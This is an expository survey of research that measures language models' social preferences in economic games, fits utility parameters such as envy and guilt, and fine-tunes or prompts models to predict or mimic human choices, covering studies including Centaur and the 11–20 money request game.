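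In sequential prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of cases, compared with 30% for people, and answered a cooperative first move with cooperation in 98%, compared with 31%. Across the six sets of payoffs, people's rate of first-move cooperation ranged from 18% to 43%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 didn't change its behaviour. Payoffs affected its choices most clearly in the ultimatum game, where it accepted an offer of 20 out of 100 points in 96% of runs but an offer of 15 in only 54%.

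GPT-4o's stated beliefs did not match its behaviour either. It expected 53% of first movers to cooperate, but it cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first. People expected 33% to cooperate, close to the 30% who did. The formula assumes that players act on their stated beliefs, which is doubtful for GPT-4o.

The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas and predicted little cooperation from others. Lu and colleagues describe this as consistent with a perfectly rational agent. A selfish first mover who expects so little cooperation should defect. But one with realistic expectations of people would have cooperated at payoffs of 80, 75, 30 and 20, where opening with cooperation earned more against the Tilburg subjects than defecting did.

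Two papers by overlapping teams give different estimates for GPT-4o:

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilburg subjects | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues, February 2026 | 0.035 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues, later in 2026 | 0.18 | 0.67 | about 0 | not given |

GPT-4o's estimated guilt is much higher than people's in both rows, but its estimated envy is about a fifth of the human level in one and slightly above it in the other. Both papers describe fifty sessions of the same 18 games. The gap between the two envy estimates is about 28 times the standard error in the February paper, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the data are the same. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the study by Lu and colleagues and may have taken their figures from it.

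The choices in the February paper fit the lower figure better. With an α of 0.18 and a κ of zero, accepting 20 points when the other player gets 80 scores 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2, and refusing scores 10. GPT-4o should then have refused in most runs, but it accepted in 96% of them. The February estimates predict acceptance in about 87%. This check is not conclusive, because the estimates for people also underpredict acceptance in the same game.

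The papers also differ on how typical GPT-4o is. Chen and colleagues write that other frontier models show similar patterns, but the two small reasoning models in the February paper show nearly the opposite. GPT-4o is also several generations old. A developer should measure the model she plans to train rather than assume it starts out too generous.

### Open models and a reworded dictator game

The Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) measured the preferences of ten models with openly available weights, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. Most are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

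The main test was a dictator game, in which the model chose what share of a pot to offer another player. If the other player refused, the model kept everything, so a selfish model had no reason to offer anything. Most models still offered close to half when they played the game themselves, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. In a control game, the other player could take either share, so even a selfish player should divide the pot equally. The models generally did, which suggests that they could follow the basic structure of such games.

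Small changes in the model's role had large effects on how much it gave away. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving about 6% when it advised the player who divided the pot. It offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it as the player, and about 51% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then asked it to take the player's part. Llama 4 Scout recommended about 1% as an adviser and offered roughly 45% as a player. Cook and colleagues also found that models became more self-interested when the prompt hid the social setting, such as by presenting the division as a currency exchange.

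Prompts for an agent that will handle purchases or payments may look more like a currency exchange than a dictator game. A developer who measured guilt only in the standard wording could therefore expect fairness that the agent will not show in use.

Cook and colleagues fitted a formula with penalties for being ahead and behind, again using a logit rule. They use α for being ahead and β for being behind, the reverse of the Tilburg notation. After conversion from logarithms, the penalty for being ahead was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. They give a human benchmark of about 0.42. They could not fit Gemma 3 because its answers never varied.

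By these estimates, most of the models dislike inequality considerably more than people do. The direction is plausible, but the size of the gap is less certain. Giving away another dollar costs the model a dollar and reduces its lead by two, so any penalty above 0.5 per dollar of lead makes an equal split the best choice. Penalties of 1.5 and 3.7 both predict an offer of half and differ only in how often they predict other offers. The estimated penalties therefore depend heavily on how the formula treats noise.

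The models' explanations also suggest that they sometimes respond as if they were playing the famous ultimatum game instead of the game they were given, although a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its choice. Gemma 3 justified an offer of nearly nothing with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", but it had no need to bet, because it would keep the whole pot if the other player refused. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by citing evidence that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, which is irrelevant for the same reason. Both explanations would make sense in the ultimatum game. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the models' knowledge of such experiments from their preferences.

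Another task tested patience by having a job-seeker either accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. The choices imply a discount factor, the weight given to future income relative to present income. The models' answers were harder to reconcile with any stable preference than their answers in the dictator game, so consistency in a simple one-off choice is weak evidence of consistency in a longer task.

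### What the data cannot pin down

A parameter is weakly identified when very different values of it explain the data almost equally well. This happens to κ whenever a player expects others to act as she does, because the formula compares her payoff when others act as she expects with her payoff when they act like her, and the two are then equal. Lu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the estimated κ for their self-interested agent was 0.17, although its training examples assumed a κ of zero.

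More runs would not solve the problem, because they repeat the same uninformative choices. The researcher needs games in which the competing explanations predict different moves. The Tilburg payoffs do this well for people but less well for GPT-4o. In the trust games and prisoner's dilemmas, a selfish second mover always has to give something up to repay cooperation. If κ is zero, repaying is the better move whenever β exceeds

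(T − R) / (T − S)

Across the twelve games, this threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56. The Tilburg subjects' estimate of 0.24 is within that range, so the formula predicts that they will repay in some games and not in others. GPT-4o's estimate of 0.61 is above all the thresholds. A model with that much guilt should repay in every game, but so should a model that ignores payoffs and follows the rule "cooperate whenever possible". Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be applying such a fixed rule.

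Payoffs may affect GPT-4o's choices slightly. Its three lowest repayment rates, 86%, 88% and 90%, came in the three games with the highest thresholds, and it repaid at least 98% of the time in the other nine games. A guilt parameter predicts this pattern, but the evidence rests on about 18 failures to repay in 150 runs of those three games.

A trust game with payoffs of 90, 30, 20 and 10 would be a better test. Giving back leaves both players with 30, while keeping leaves the trustee with 90 and the investor with 10. With a β of 0.61, keeping scores 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2 and giving back scores 30, so the fitted formula predicts that GPT-4o will keep the money. The fixed rule predicts that it will give back, so GPT-4o's choice would help distinguish the formula from the rule, which the original 18 games could not do.

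Even a formula that passed this test would describe what the model does without showing that anything inside it resembles guilt. Lu and colleagues call their estimates "pseudo-true values", meaning the values that make the assumed formula fit best, whether or not the formula is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. Their proof applies to the Tilburg subjects too, so researchers add assumptions, such as the logit rule, to get an answer.

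Chen and colleagues point out that a few parameters can summarize any set of choices, so they ask that a behavioural profile also predict behaviour beyond the games used to estimate it. A developer can test this with little effort before any training by fitting the parameters on two of the three kinds of game, predicting the third, and comparing her errors with those of a simple rule such as "always cooperate". If the rule predicts as well as the formula, she should report the rule, and she should not interpret a later change in β as a change in the agent's guilt.

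## Fine-tuning or prompting a model to reproduce recorded choices

A four-parameter utility function does not account for everything people do, even in the 18 games used to fit it. Some researchers therefore fine-tune a language model on the recorded choices instead, or write prompts that make an unchanged model choose as people did. Both methods produce a predictor of human behaviour, and its value to a developer depends mostly on how well it predicts in situations that were not used to build it.

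### How Centaur learned from choices

Binz and colleagues built Centaur on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Retraining all of them would take a great deal of memory, so the researchers kept them fixed, in a compressed form, and trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W. With an adapter, it calculates

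XW + α × XL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are much thinner tables and α sets how much they count. In Centaur, L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so the adapters add only 0.15% to the number of weights. Training them on Psych-101 took about five days on one graphics card.

The training objective counts only the human responses. If a transcript ends with a trustee pressing K, the instructions and payoffs add nothing to the loss, and the choice adds −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to K. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

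This loss favours a model that matches how people's answers vary. Suppose 27% of trustees give back and nothing in the transcripts shows which ones. The average loss is lowest, at 0.58, for a model that assigns a 27% chance to giving back. It is 0.69 for a model that assigns 50%, and 1.25 for one that assigns 99% to "keep". Even a perfect model could not get below 0.58 here, so a loss figure is hard to interpret without a comparison.

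### New participants, stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%, then on experiments that were not in Psych-101. Each percentage in the table is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to what people did, calculated from the average loss.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive models |
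|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Known task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | No comparison |

The cognitive models are 14 published models of particular kinds of task, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than these models did in all but one experiment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models, because each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices in the session to adjust its predictions to that person. Fitting the cognitive models to individuals would probably have narrowed the gap.

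The second test used a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and on arrival the participant asks one of two aliens for treasure. Centaur's predictions evidently don't depend on the word "spaceship", but the decisions have the same structure in both versions, so this is not a held-out setting.

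One test used three slot machines, while Psych-101 contains many experiments with two machines but none with three. The cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would give each option a probability of 33%. Centaur did much better, although it had some help from Psych-101 experiments with more than three machines. The logical reasoning test was the least similar of the three to Psych-101. Fine-tuning improved the predictions there, but they remained poor. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur captured behaviour in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, and that smaller models and models without fine-tuning did so less consistently.

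In all these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from that person's actual earlier choices. An agent acts on a history that it has produced itself, so its errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur under this harder condition in three tasks. In the two-step task, some simulated players repeated choices that had just been rewarded, some planned ahead using the ships' usual destinations, and some mixed the two, much as people do. In the third task, Centaur predicted moves in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about an artificial player with matched statistics. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player.

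### Does the model read the task?

People often repeat earlier choices in these experiments, so a model could predict many choices from the preceding ones without using the meaning of the options. Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by cutting the prompts down to the history of choices. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions, left only the choices, or inserted misleading instructions. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of this work, Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with the choice history alone. Each team covered only four experiments.

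Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the problem as overfitting. Centaur did well on new participants, whereas an overfitted model normally does badly on them. But a model that relies on repetition will also do well if new participants repeat their own choices as much as the old ones did.

Oh and Gobet, who had no part in building Centaur, give the fullest answer to whether these models only continue patterns in the choices. Replacing stimuli and feedback with placeholders removed about three-quarters of what their own models had learned and left the models doing worse than chance across 27 experiments. Shuffling the order of trials in two experiments made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where a participant's responses determined what came next. A model that only continued patterns in the choices should not behave this way.

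The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If a prompt has no instructions but still includes lines such as "You press R. You win 5 points", a reader can often work out the task. The results do conflict on prompts with only the choice history, which may be partly because one set covers four experiments and the other 27. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models, which were much smaller than Centaur. Those models did worse than chance, so the unfamiliar placeholders may have misled them. If so, the three-quarters figure overstates how much the models normally draw from the details.

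*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers did tasks such as working out what a piece of code would print or rating how readable it was. Compared with Llama's, Centaur's predictions were closer to the programmers' answers, depended less on earlier trials and benefited more from information about the task. The last two results are the opposite of what the shortcut explanation predicts.

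A developer can't tell from averages whether a model is following its instructions, and an agent that ignores them would be dangerous. She can check her own model by swapping the labels of two buttons, or raising the payoff for giving back from 50 to 70, and seeing whether its predictions change as people's choices do.

### A good fit without a human-like process

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating accurate predictions as evidence that a model works as the human mind does. To show that other systems can match Centaur, they tested five general-purpose models, none trained on Psych-101, on the two-step task. A retrieval program looked up information about the task's rewards and added it to each model's prompt. The models' losses ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 0.51 reported for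 Centaur.

Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable. They estimated each probability by asking a model for the same decision 150 times, while Centaur's probabilities come straight from the model. A bigger problem is that the prompts included information about the reward on the current trial, which people in the two-step task see only after choosing. When a control experiment removed this information, the loss rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, about the same as random guessing. Most of the models' success therefore seems to have come from information that the participants did not have, and the experiment gives little reason to think that retrieval can replace training on human choices.

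Their conceptual argument does not depend on this experiment. Many different processes can produce the same choices. Da Pelo and colleagues compared Centaur with four features that are necessary for the two-step task according to theories of human learning, and found only one, the ability to keep earlier information available. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur comes with no proposed mechanism, and that the same kind of model could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player doesn't refute this, because nobody had trained it on that player.

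Binz and colleagues described turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, and they gave an example of how Centaur could help. In an experiment on product choice, participants saw ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices less well than Centaur did. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A rule that took a weighted average of the two considerations fitted as well as Centaur and was easy to understand. An agent developer could use the same method to replace an opaque predictor with a rule that users can inspect.

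### Smaller models and other ways to train them

A developer may not need a model with 70 billion weights. In August 2026, Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on Psych-101. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B reduced its loss on new participants from 0.731 to 0.528. Using the version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights instead reduced the loss by only another 0.019. With larger adapters, Qwen3-0.6B matched a reproduction of Centaur.

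Model size mattered much more on held-out experiments. Oh and Gobet used 18 from Psych-201 and focused on eight comparable models. The eight models' losses had differed by less than 0.03 on new participants, but on these experiments they ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted these experiments better than Qwen3-14B did without fine-tuning, although all fourteen had beaten it on new participants in familiar experiments. A developer who tested only on new participants would conclude that the smallest model was good enough, and then deploy an agent that predicts people in new situations less well than a larger model without fine-tuning.

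Oh and Gobet started from models without chatbot training because *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* had found that this training makes models fit human behaviour less well. Most agents run on models that have had this training, so a developer may have to choose between a model that predicts human behaviour well and one that follows instructions reliably.

Kolluri and colleagues trained their Socrates models on SocSci210, extending the approach to survey experiments. Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed the training method, applying reinforcement learning to risky choices. Their model writes out its reasoning about the gambles before it predicts what a person will choose. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Oh and Gobet, summarizing the study, report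 that the written reasoning was causally linked to the accuracy of the predictions. This doesn't mean that people reason the same way, since the training rewards any text that leads to good predictions.

Anyone who uses this method needs to choose the reward carefully. Suppose the model earns a point whenever its prediction matches a trustee's choice, and 27% of trustees give back. A model that always predicts "keep" is right 73% of the time. One that predicts "give back" in 27% of cases, in line with people's behaviour, is right only

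0.27² + 0.73² ≈ 61%

of the time. Training would therefore remove the generous minority from the model's predictions. The developer can avoid this by having the model state a probability and rewarding it with a scoring rule, such as the quadratic one that researchers use to pay people for honest estimates.

### Prompts that fit more than one game

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) choose the model's prompts and leave its weights unchanged. They explain the main difficulty with an invented example in which eight people play a dictator game with $20 each and give away $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. A language model told "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" reproduces these offers well. Suppose that a model told "You are self-interested but fair" does too.

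The standard safeguard against overfitting is to choose the prompt using half of the data and test it on the other half. Both prompts pass this test because the other half also consists of offers between $6 and $9. The random-number prompt has overfitted to the whole experiment, and its flaw shows up only in a different game, such as one in which people divide $5 and give away $1 or $2. There it calls for offers of more than $5, while the fairness prompt can still produce offers a little below half. Centaur's test on new participants has the same limitation as splitting the data from the $20 game.

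The method therefore has four steps:

1. Find human data from at least two games in which people probably decide for similar reasons.
2. Write candidate prompts based on a theory of those reasons.
3. Fit a mixture of the prompts to one game.
4. Keep the mixture only if it also predicts the other game better than the model does without a prompt.

In step 3, each prompt θ gives a distribution of answers P_θ. An optimizer looks for nonnegative weights *w*_θ that sum to 1 and bring the combined distribution Σ *w*_θ P_θ as close as possible to that of people's answers. If a prompt has a weight of 0.47, 47% of the simulated players get it.

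Manning and Horton applied this to the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. Among 108 students, 12% asked for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. GPT-4o without a special prompt asked for 19 in 87% of runs.

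Most of the ten candidate prompts told GPT-4o how many steps ahead to think. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to a prompt for a player who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3, and 34% to one for a player who varies between levels 0 and 5. Most of the rest went to a prompt for picking lower numbers at random. Manning and Horton measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 2.7 for the unprompted model to 0.3 for the mixture.

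The mixture reduced the error in two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run. In the first, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels before any bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing extra, and the error fell from 0.93 to 0.15. In the second, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus against one who asks for 11, and the error fell from 0.95 to 0.28.

For comparison, Manning and Horton fitted prompts with no plausible connection to the game. When the prompts were historical figures, 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar, and the fit was still poor. A set of ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17" fitted the original game perfectly, because the weights could copy people's answers. Both sets then did worse than the unprompted model on the two variants of the game. A perfect fit to one game was therefore no evidence that the agents would transfer to another.

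### 1,500 new games

The mixture also reduced the unprompted model's error by 53–73% on four new games played by 955 people recruited online. These games still closely resembled the original, so Manning and Horton generated a set of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the points for each number, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one game, players pick a number from 5 to 14 and receive two points fewer than their number, and both get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Some games reward cooperation, while in others only one player can win the bonus. Almost none of the games can have appeared in GPT-4o's training data.

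Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. Participants received 50 cents, and 1% also received their points in dollars, an average of $23. The agents were the same mixture as before, with weights fitted months earlier to the 108 students.

On average, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the unprompted model gave them. The ratio was 1.48 against a cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random and the others respond to a mix of players who think fewer steps ahead than they do. It was 1.38 against Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The agents predicted choices better than the unprompted model in 72% of games, than the cognitive hierarchy model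 in 64%, and than Nash equilibrium in 62%.

These ratios look less impressive next to another of the paper's benchmarks, a uniform forecast, which gives every available number the same probability and needs no theory or model. The agents beat it by a factor of only 1.22, and the other three methods did worse than it. Dividing the ratios shows that the unprompted model gave people's choices only about 79% of the probability that the uniform forecast gave them. The figures for the equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy were 88% and 82%.

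The number the agents considered most likely still matched the person's choice 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess. The overall ratio is lower than this suggests because the scoring heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. To limit the effect of any single unexpected choice, Manning and Horton mixed 20% random play into the predictions of the agents, the unprompted model and the equilibrium. The agents kept their lead with 5%, 10% or 30% random play.

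Because the games were sampled at random, the average advantage should hold across the whole family of 883,320 games, including those that nobody played. It may not extend to games outside the family, and three players per game are too few to show which individual games the agents predict well.

### Why other attempts at the same game failed

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) also used the 11–20 game and warned against substituting language models for people. They found that nearly all advanced approaches failed to reproduce the distribution of human requests, across many models. According to Manning and Horton, these approaches included different prompt styles, fine-tuning and demographic profiles, and the models still mostly chose 19.

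The two results are compatible. Manning and Horton saw the same failure in GPT-4o before they added their prompts. A demographic profile doesn't specify how many steps ahead a person thinks. If every simulated player thinks one step ahead, they all ask for 19, whatever their age or income. The successful agents had prompts about reasoning and were mixed in proportions fitted to human answers.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, offers a similar explanation. It tests versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and concludes that each behaves like a player with a fixed depth of reasoning, which depends on the model's size. Making the output more random spreads the answers around that depth, but does not produce a mix of players who think one step ahead and players who think three. A model's answers can therefore vary about as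 much as human answers but follow a different pattern.

Arad and Rubinstein had designed their game to measure levels of reasoning and had already explained their results with a mixture of levels, so Manning and Horton could write their prompts from a theory that they knew suited the data. A developer may have no comparable theory for decisions such as how to answer an angry customer.

They also tested only how people play a game the first time. Teo looked at ten rounds of a public goods game, in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. People start by contributing about half of their money and then gradually give less. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them, even when the prompt identified the last round. A mixture of fixed prompts might reproduce people's opening moves in a long negotiation but still miss how they respond to what happens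 next.

### Using predictions to make decisions

An agent can use a good predictor to estimate what other people are likely to do. In the trust game with payoffs of 80, 50, 30 and 20, a selfish investor gets 50 points if the trustee gives back, 20 if the trustee doesn't, and 30 for not investing. If the agent correctly predicts that 27% of trustees will give back, it expects 28.1 points from investing and should keep the certain 30. When giving back yields 70 points for each player, 51% of trustees do so, investing is worth 45.5 points, and the agent should invest. Small errors can matter near the threshold. If the agent predicted 35% in the first game, it would invest and lose about two points on average.

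When the agent is the trustee, the same predictor doesn't determine what the agent should do. The developer has to decide separately whether the agent should imitate people at all, and a lower loss doesn't show that it should.

A model that imitates people accurately also reproduces their mistakes. In the two-step task, planning ahead earns the most treasure, but many people partly rely on repeating whatever choice was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mixture, which is what a model meant to predict people should do. But an agent that chose this way on a user's behalf would earn less treasure than one that always planned.

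Better predictions can even make an agent treat people worse. In the ultimatum game with payoffs of 80, 50, 20 and 10, 88% of the Tilburg subjects accepted an offer that left them with 20 points and the proposer with 80. A selfish agent that predicts this expects

0.88 × 80 + 0.12 × 10 = 71.6

points from the unequal offer, compared with 50 from an equal split, so it makes the unequal offer. If it had expected most people to refuse, it would have split the points equally. An agent with the same prediction but a guilt parameter β of 0.5 subtracts half of the 52.8 points by which it expects to end up ahead. The unequal offer then scores 45.2, and the agent offers an equal split.

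## Training on choices computed from a utility function

A developer who has chosen a utility function can train an agent without using recorded human choices as training answers. She calculates what someone with that function would do in many games and fine-tunes a model on the results. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, once for *homo economicus* and once for *homo moralis*. The training changed the model's behaviour considerably, but neither agent reliably follows its utility function.

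### From a formula to 400 examples

All the training examples are sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Lu and colleagues produced them in seven steps:

1. Choose a utility function. *Homo economicus* has no envy, guilt or Kantian weight. *Homo moralis* has a Kantian weight κ of 0.5 and no envy or guilt.
2. Draw four whole numbers between 0 and 100 as payoffs, with T > R > P > S.
3. Fix what the agent believes about the other player: 33% of first movers cooperate, 28% of second movers answer cooperation with cooperation, and 11% answer defection with cooperation.
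4. Find the plan with the highest score.
5. Keep the game if rival types, such as altruists or people who dislike inequality, would play it differently. Of the 400 examples for each agent, 320 passed this filter, and the other 80 were a random selection.
6. Write out the calculation, a short explanation and a code for the best plan.
7. Fine-tune GPT-4o on these texts through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

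Human data are used only for the beliefs in step 3 and for the choice of model, which includes a Kantian term because van Leeuwen and Alger had found that it helps explain what people do. The weight of 0.5 was not estimated from human data; the pooled estimate for the Tilburg subjects was 0.10.

The beliefs are the Tilburg subjects' average guesses about one another, though Lu and colleagues describe them as the rates at which the subjects cooperated. The actual rates were 30%, 31% and 6%. A more serious problem is that the beliefs stay the same whatever the payoffs. At payoffs of 80, 75, 30 and 20, a selfish first mover would have done better against the Tilburg subjects by cooperating. But with the fixed beliefs, he expects 35.4 points from cooperating and 35.5 from defecting, so the pipeline would record defection as the correct answer. A developer could avoid this by estimating how people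 respond to payoffs and using a separate prediction for each game.

### One game, two best plans

In one example, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. A selfish second mover always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. A selfish first mover expects

0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

points from cooperating and

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

from defecting, so he cooperates. The code for this plan is 1|0|0. The first digit is the opening move, the second is the reply to cooperation and the third is the reply to defection, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

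When κ is 0.5, *homo moralis* gives equal weight to the payoff she expects under the assumed beliefs, averaged over both roles, and the payoff she would get if both players followed her plan.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Payoff if both follow the plan | Score with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1\|1\|0 | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| 1\|1\|1 | 48.3 | 81 | 64.7 |
| 1\|0\|0 | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| 0\|0\|0 | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

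*Homo economicus* considers only the first column and picks 1|0|0. *Homo moralis* gives up 1.5 points in that column to follow a plan that would yield 81 instead of 62 if everyone adopted it. It therefore reciprocates cooperation but still defects against a defector.

The moral agent's solution text has an error in the rule for the third digit. The rule includes a term only when the agent cooperates first, but it should include that term only when the agent defects first. As printed, the rule gives 1|1|1 in this example. The final answers in the training data were probably right, because the trained agent rarely answered defection with cooperation. However, some of the written reasoning may have contradicted those answers. A developer can catch such errors by recomputing each answer from the reasoning text before training.

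### A filter that left mostly one answer

The filter in step 5 is meant to prevent ambiguity, because a game that an altruist and *homo moralis* would play identically can't teach the model which of the two it should be. But the filter had a side effect for the self-interested agent.

An envious player, who dislikes falling behind, defects as first mover whenever a selfish player does, because cooperating could leave her with the lowest payoff. Both then play 0|0|0, so a filter that includes envy among the rival types discards the game. Lu and colleagues' explanation of their results suggests that their filter included envy. If so, all 320 filtered examples for *homo economicus* have the answer 1|0|0, whereas only about 12% of games have that answer if every combination of payoffs is equally likely.

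A model could then get at least 80% of its training examples right without reading the payoffs. The trained agent behaves much as if it ignored them, answering 1|0|0 in every run of all six prisoner's dilemmas in the test. With the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the better move in only one of the six.

Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that they may have biased the agent by including many games in which cooperating first is the best response, which they did to distinguish it from envious types. They also mention the dataset's small size and limited variety. A larger dataset built with the same filter would have the same imbalance, so it would be better to include enough games with each answer, even if some of them fit more than one type.

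The digits are another possible shortcut. In both training and testing, a first digit of 1 always stood for the cooperative opening move. The self-interested agent's answer began with 1 in every run of all 18 games, so these tests can't show whether it learned to cooperate first or just to begin with 1. Testing the agent with the labels swapped would show whether it uses this shortcut, and swapping them in half of the training examples would remove it.

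### The agents in three kinds of game

Lu and colleagues tested both agents in the 18 Tilburg games, with 50 runs of each. They had already tried telling GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral without training it. The table shows how often each version made the cooperative choice, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| Choice | GPT-4o | Told to be self-interested | Trained to be self-interested | Told to be moral | Trained to be moral |
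|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 97% | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Answers cooperation with cooperation | 98% | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Answers defection with cooperation | 2% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Invests in the trust game | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gives money back | 95% | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 92% | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

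The second row shows the clearest success. After fine-tuning, one agent lost almost all of GPT-4o's tendency to repay cooperation and the other kept most of it, as the formulas require.

The trust game is a fairer test because neither agent trained on it. *Homo economicus* never gives money back, but the trained agent did so in 55% of runs. It also gave money back more often when keeping it paid more. The rate was 24–40% when keeping the money paid 80 and left the investor with 20, and 66–82% when keeping it paid 90 and left the investor with 10. Self-interest can't explain this, and neither can guilt, because the guilt formula provides no stronger reason to give money back in the second set of games.

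Confusing wording may have contributed to the models' trust-game results. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix states that the second player has no choice after LEFT, but then lists payoffs for LEFT that depend on the second player's choice. If the models were given this wording, their trust-game results are hard to interpret.

With beliefs close to those of the Tilburg subjects, *homo moralis* invests in all six trust games. It gives money back in the four games where doing so yields 60 or 70 points for each player, and keeps the money in the two where giving back yields 50. The trained moral agent gave money back in every run of those four games. In the two games where it should have kept the money, it gave money back in 30% of runs in one and 100% in the other.

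Both agents also depart from their utility functions as responders in the ultimatum game. Refusing leaves each player with 10 points, so *homo economicus* accepts every offer in the experiment, and Lu and colleagues note that *homo moralis* does too. The self-interested agent accepted offers of 35 and 40 in every run, but accepted 25 in only 24% of runs and never accepted 15. The moral agent accepted 15 in 2% of runs. Untrained GPT-4o had accepted 15 in 54% of runs, and the Tilburg subjects accepted it 81% of the time, so fine-tuning moved the self-interested agent away from its utility function. Nothing obvious in the training data explains why it turns down 15 points in favour of 10.

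Lu and colleagues also report versions of both agents without "identity cues", apparently the opening message in each training example that defines the agent's identity and goals. They describe the differences in consistency as small, but behaviour differed considerably. Without the cues, the self-interested agent gave money back in 9% of runs instead of 55%, although it still never accepted 15 points.

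The moral agent without identity cues follows its formula closely in some games. In the two trust games where *homo moralis* keeps the money, it gave back in 0% and 16% of runs, and it always gave back in the other four. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it always played 0|0|1, which means it defects when moving first, and when moving second it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. This plan ties with 1|0|0 for the best score under the formula. If both players follow it, one gets 90 and the other 10, an average of 50, while mutual cooperation yields only 45 each. A model that had only learned to be nice would not play this way, so this result is the best evidence that the training taught something about how payoffs and choices are related.

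### Testing the claim of coherence

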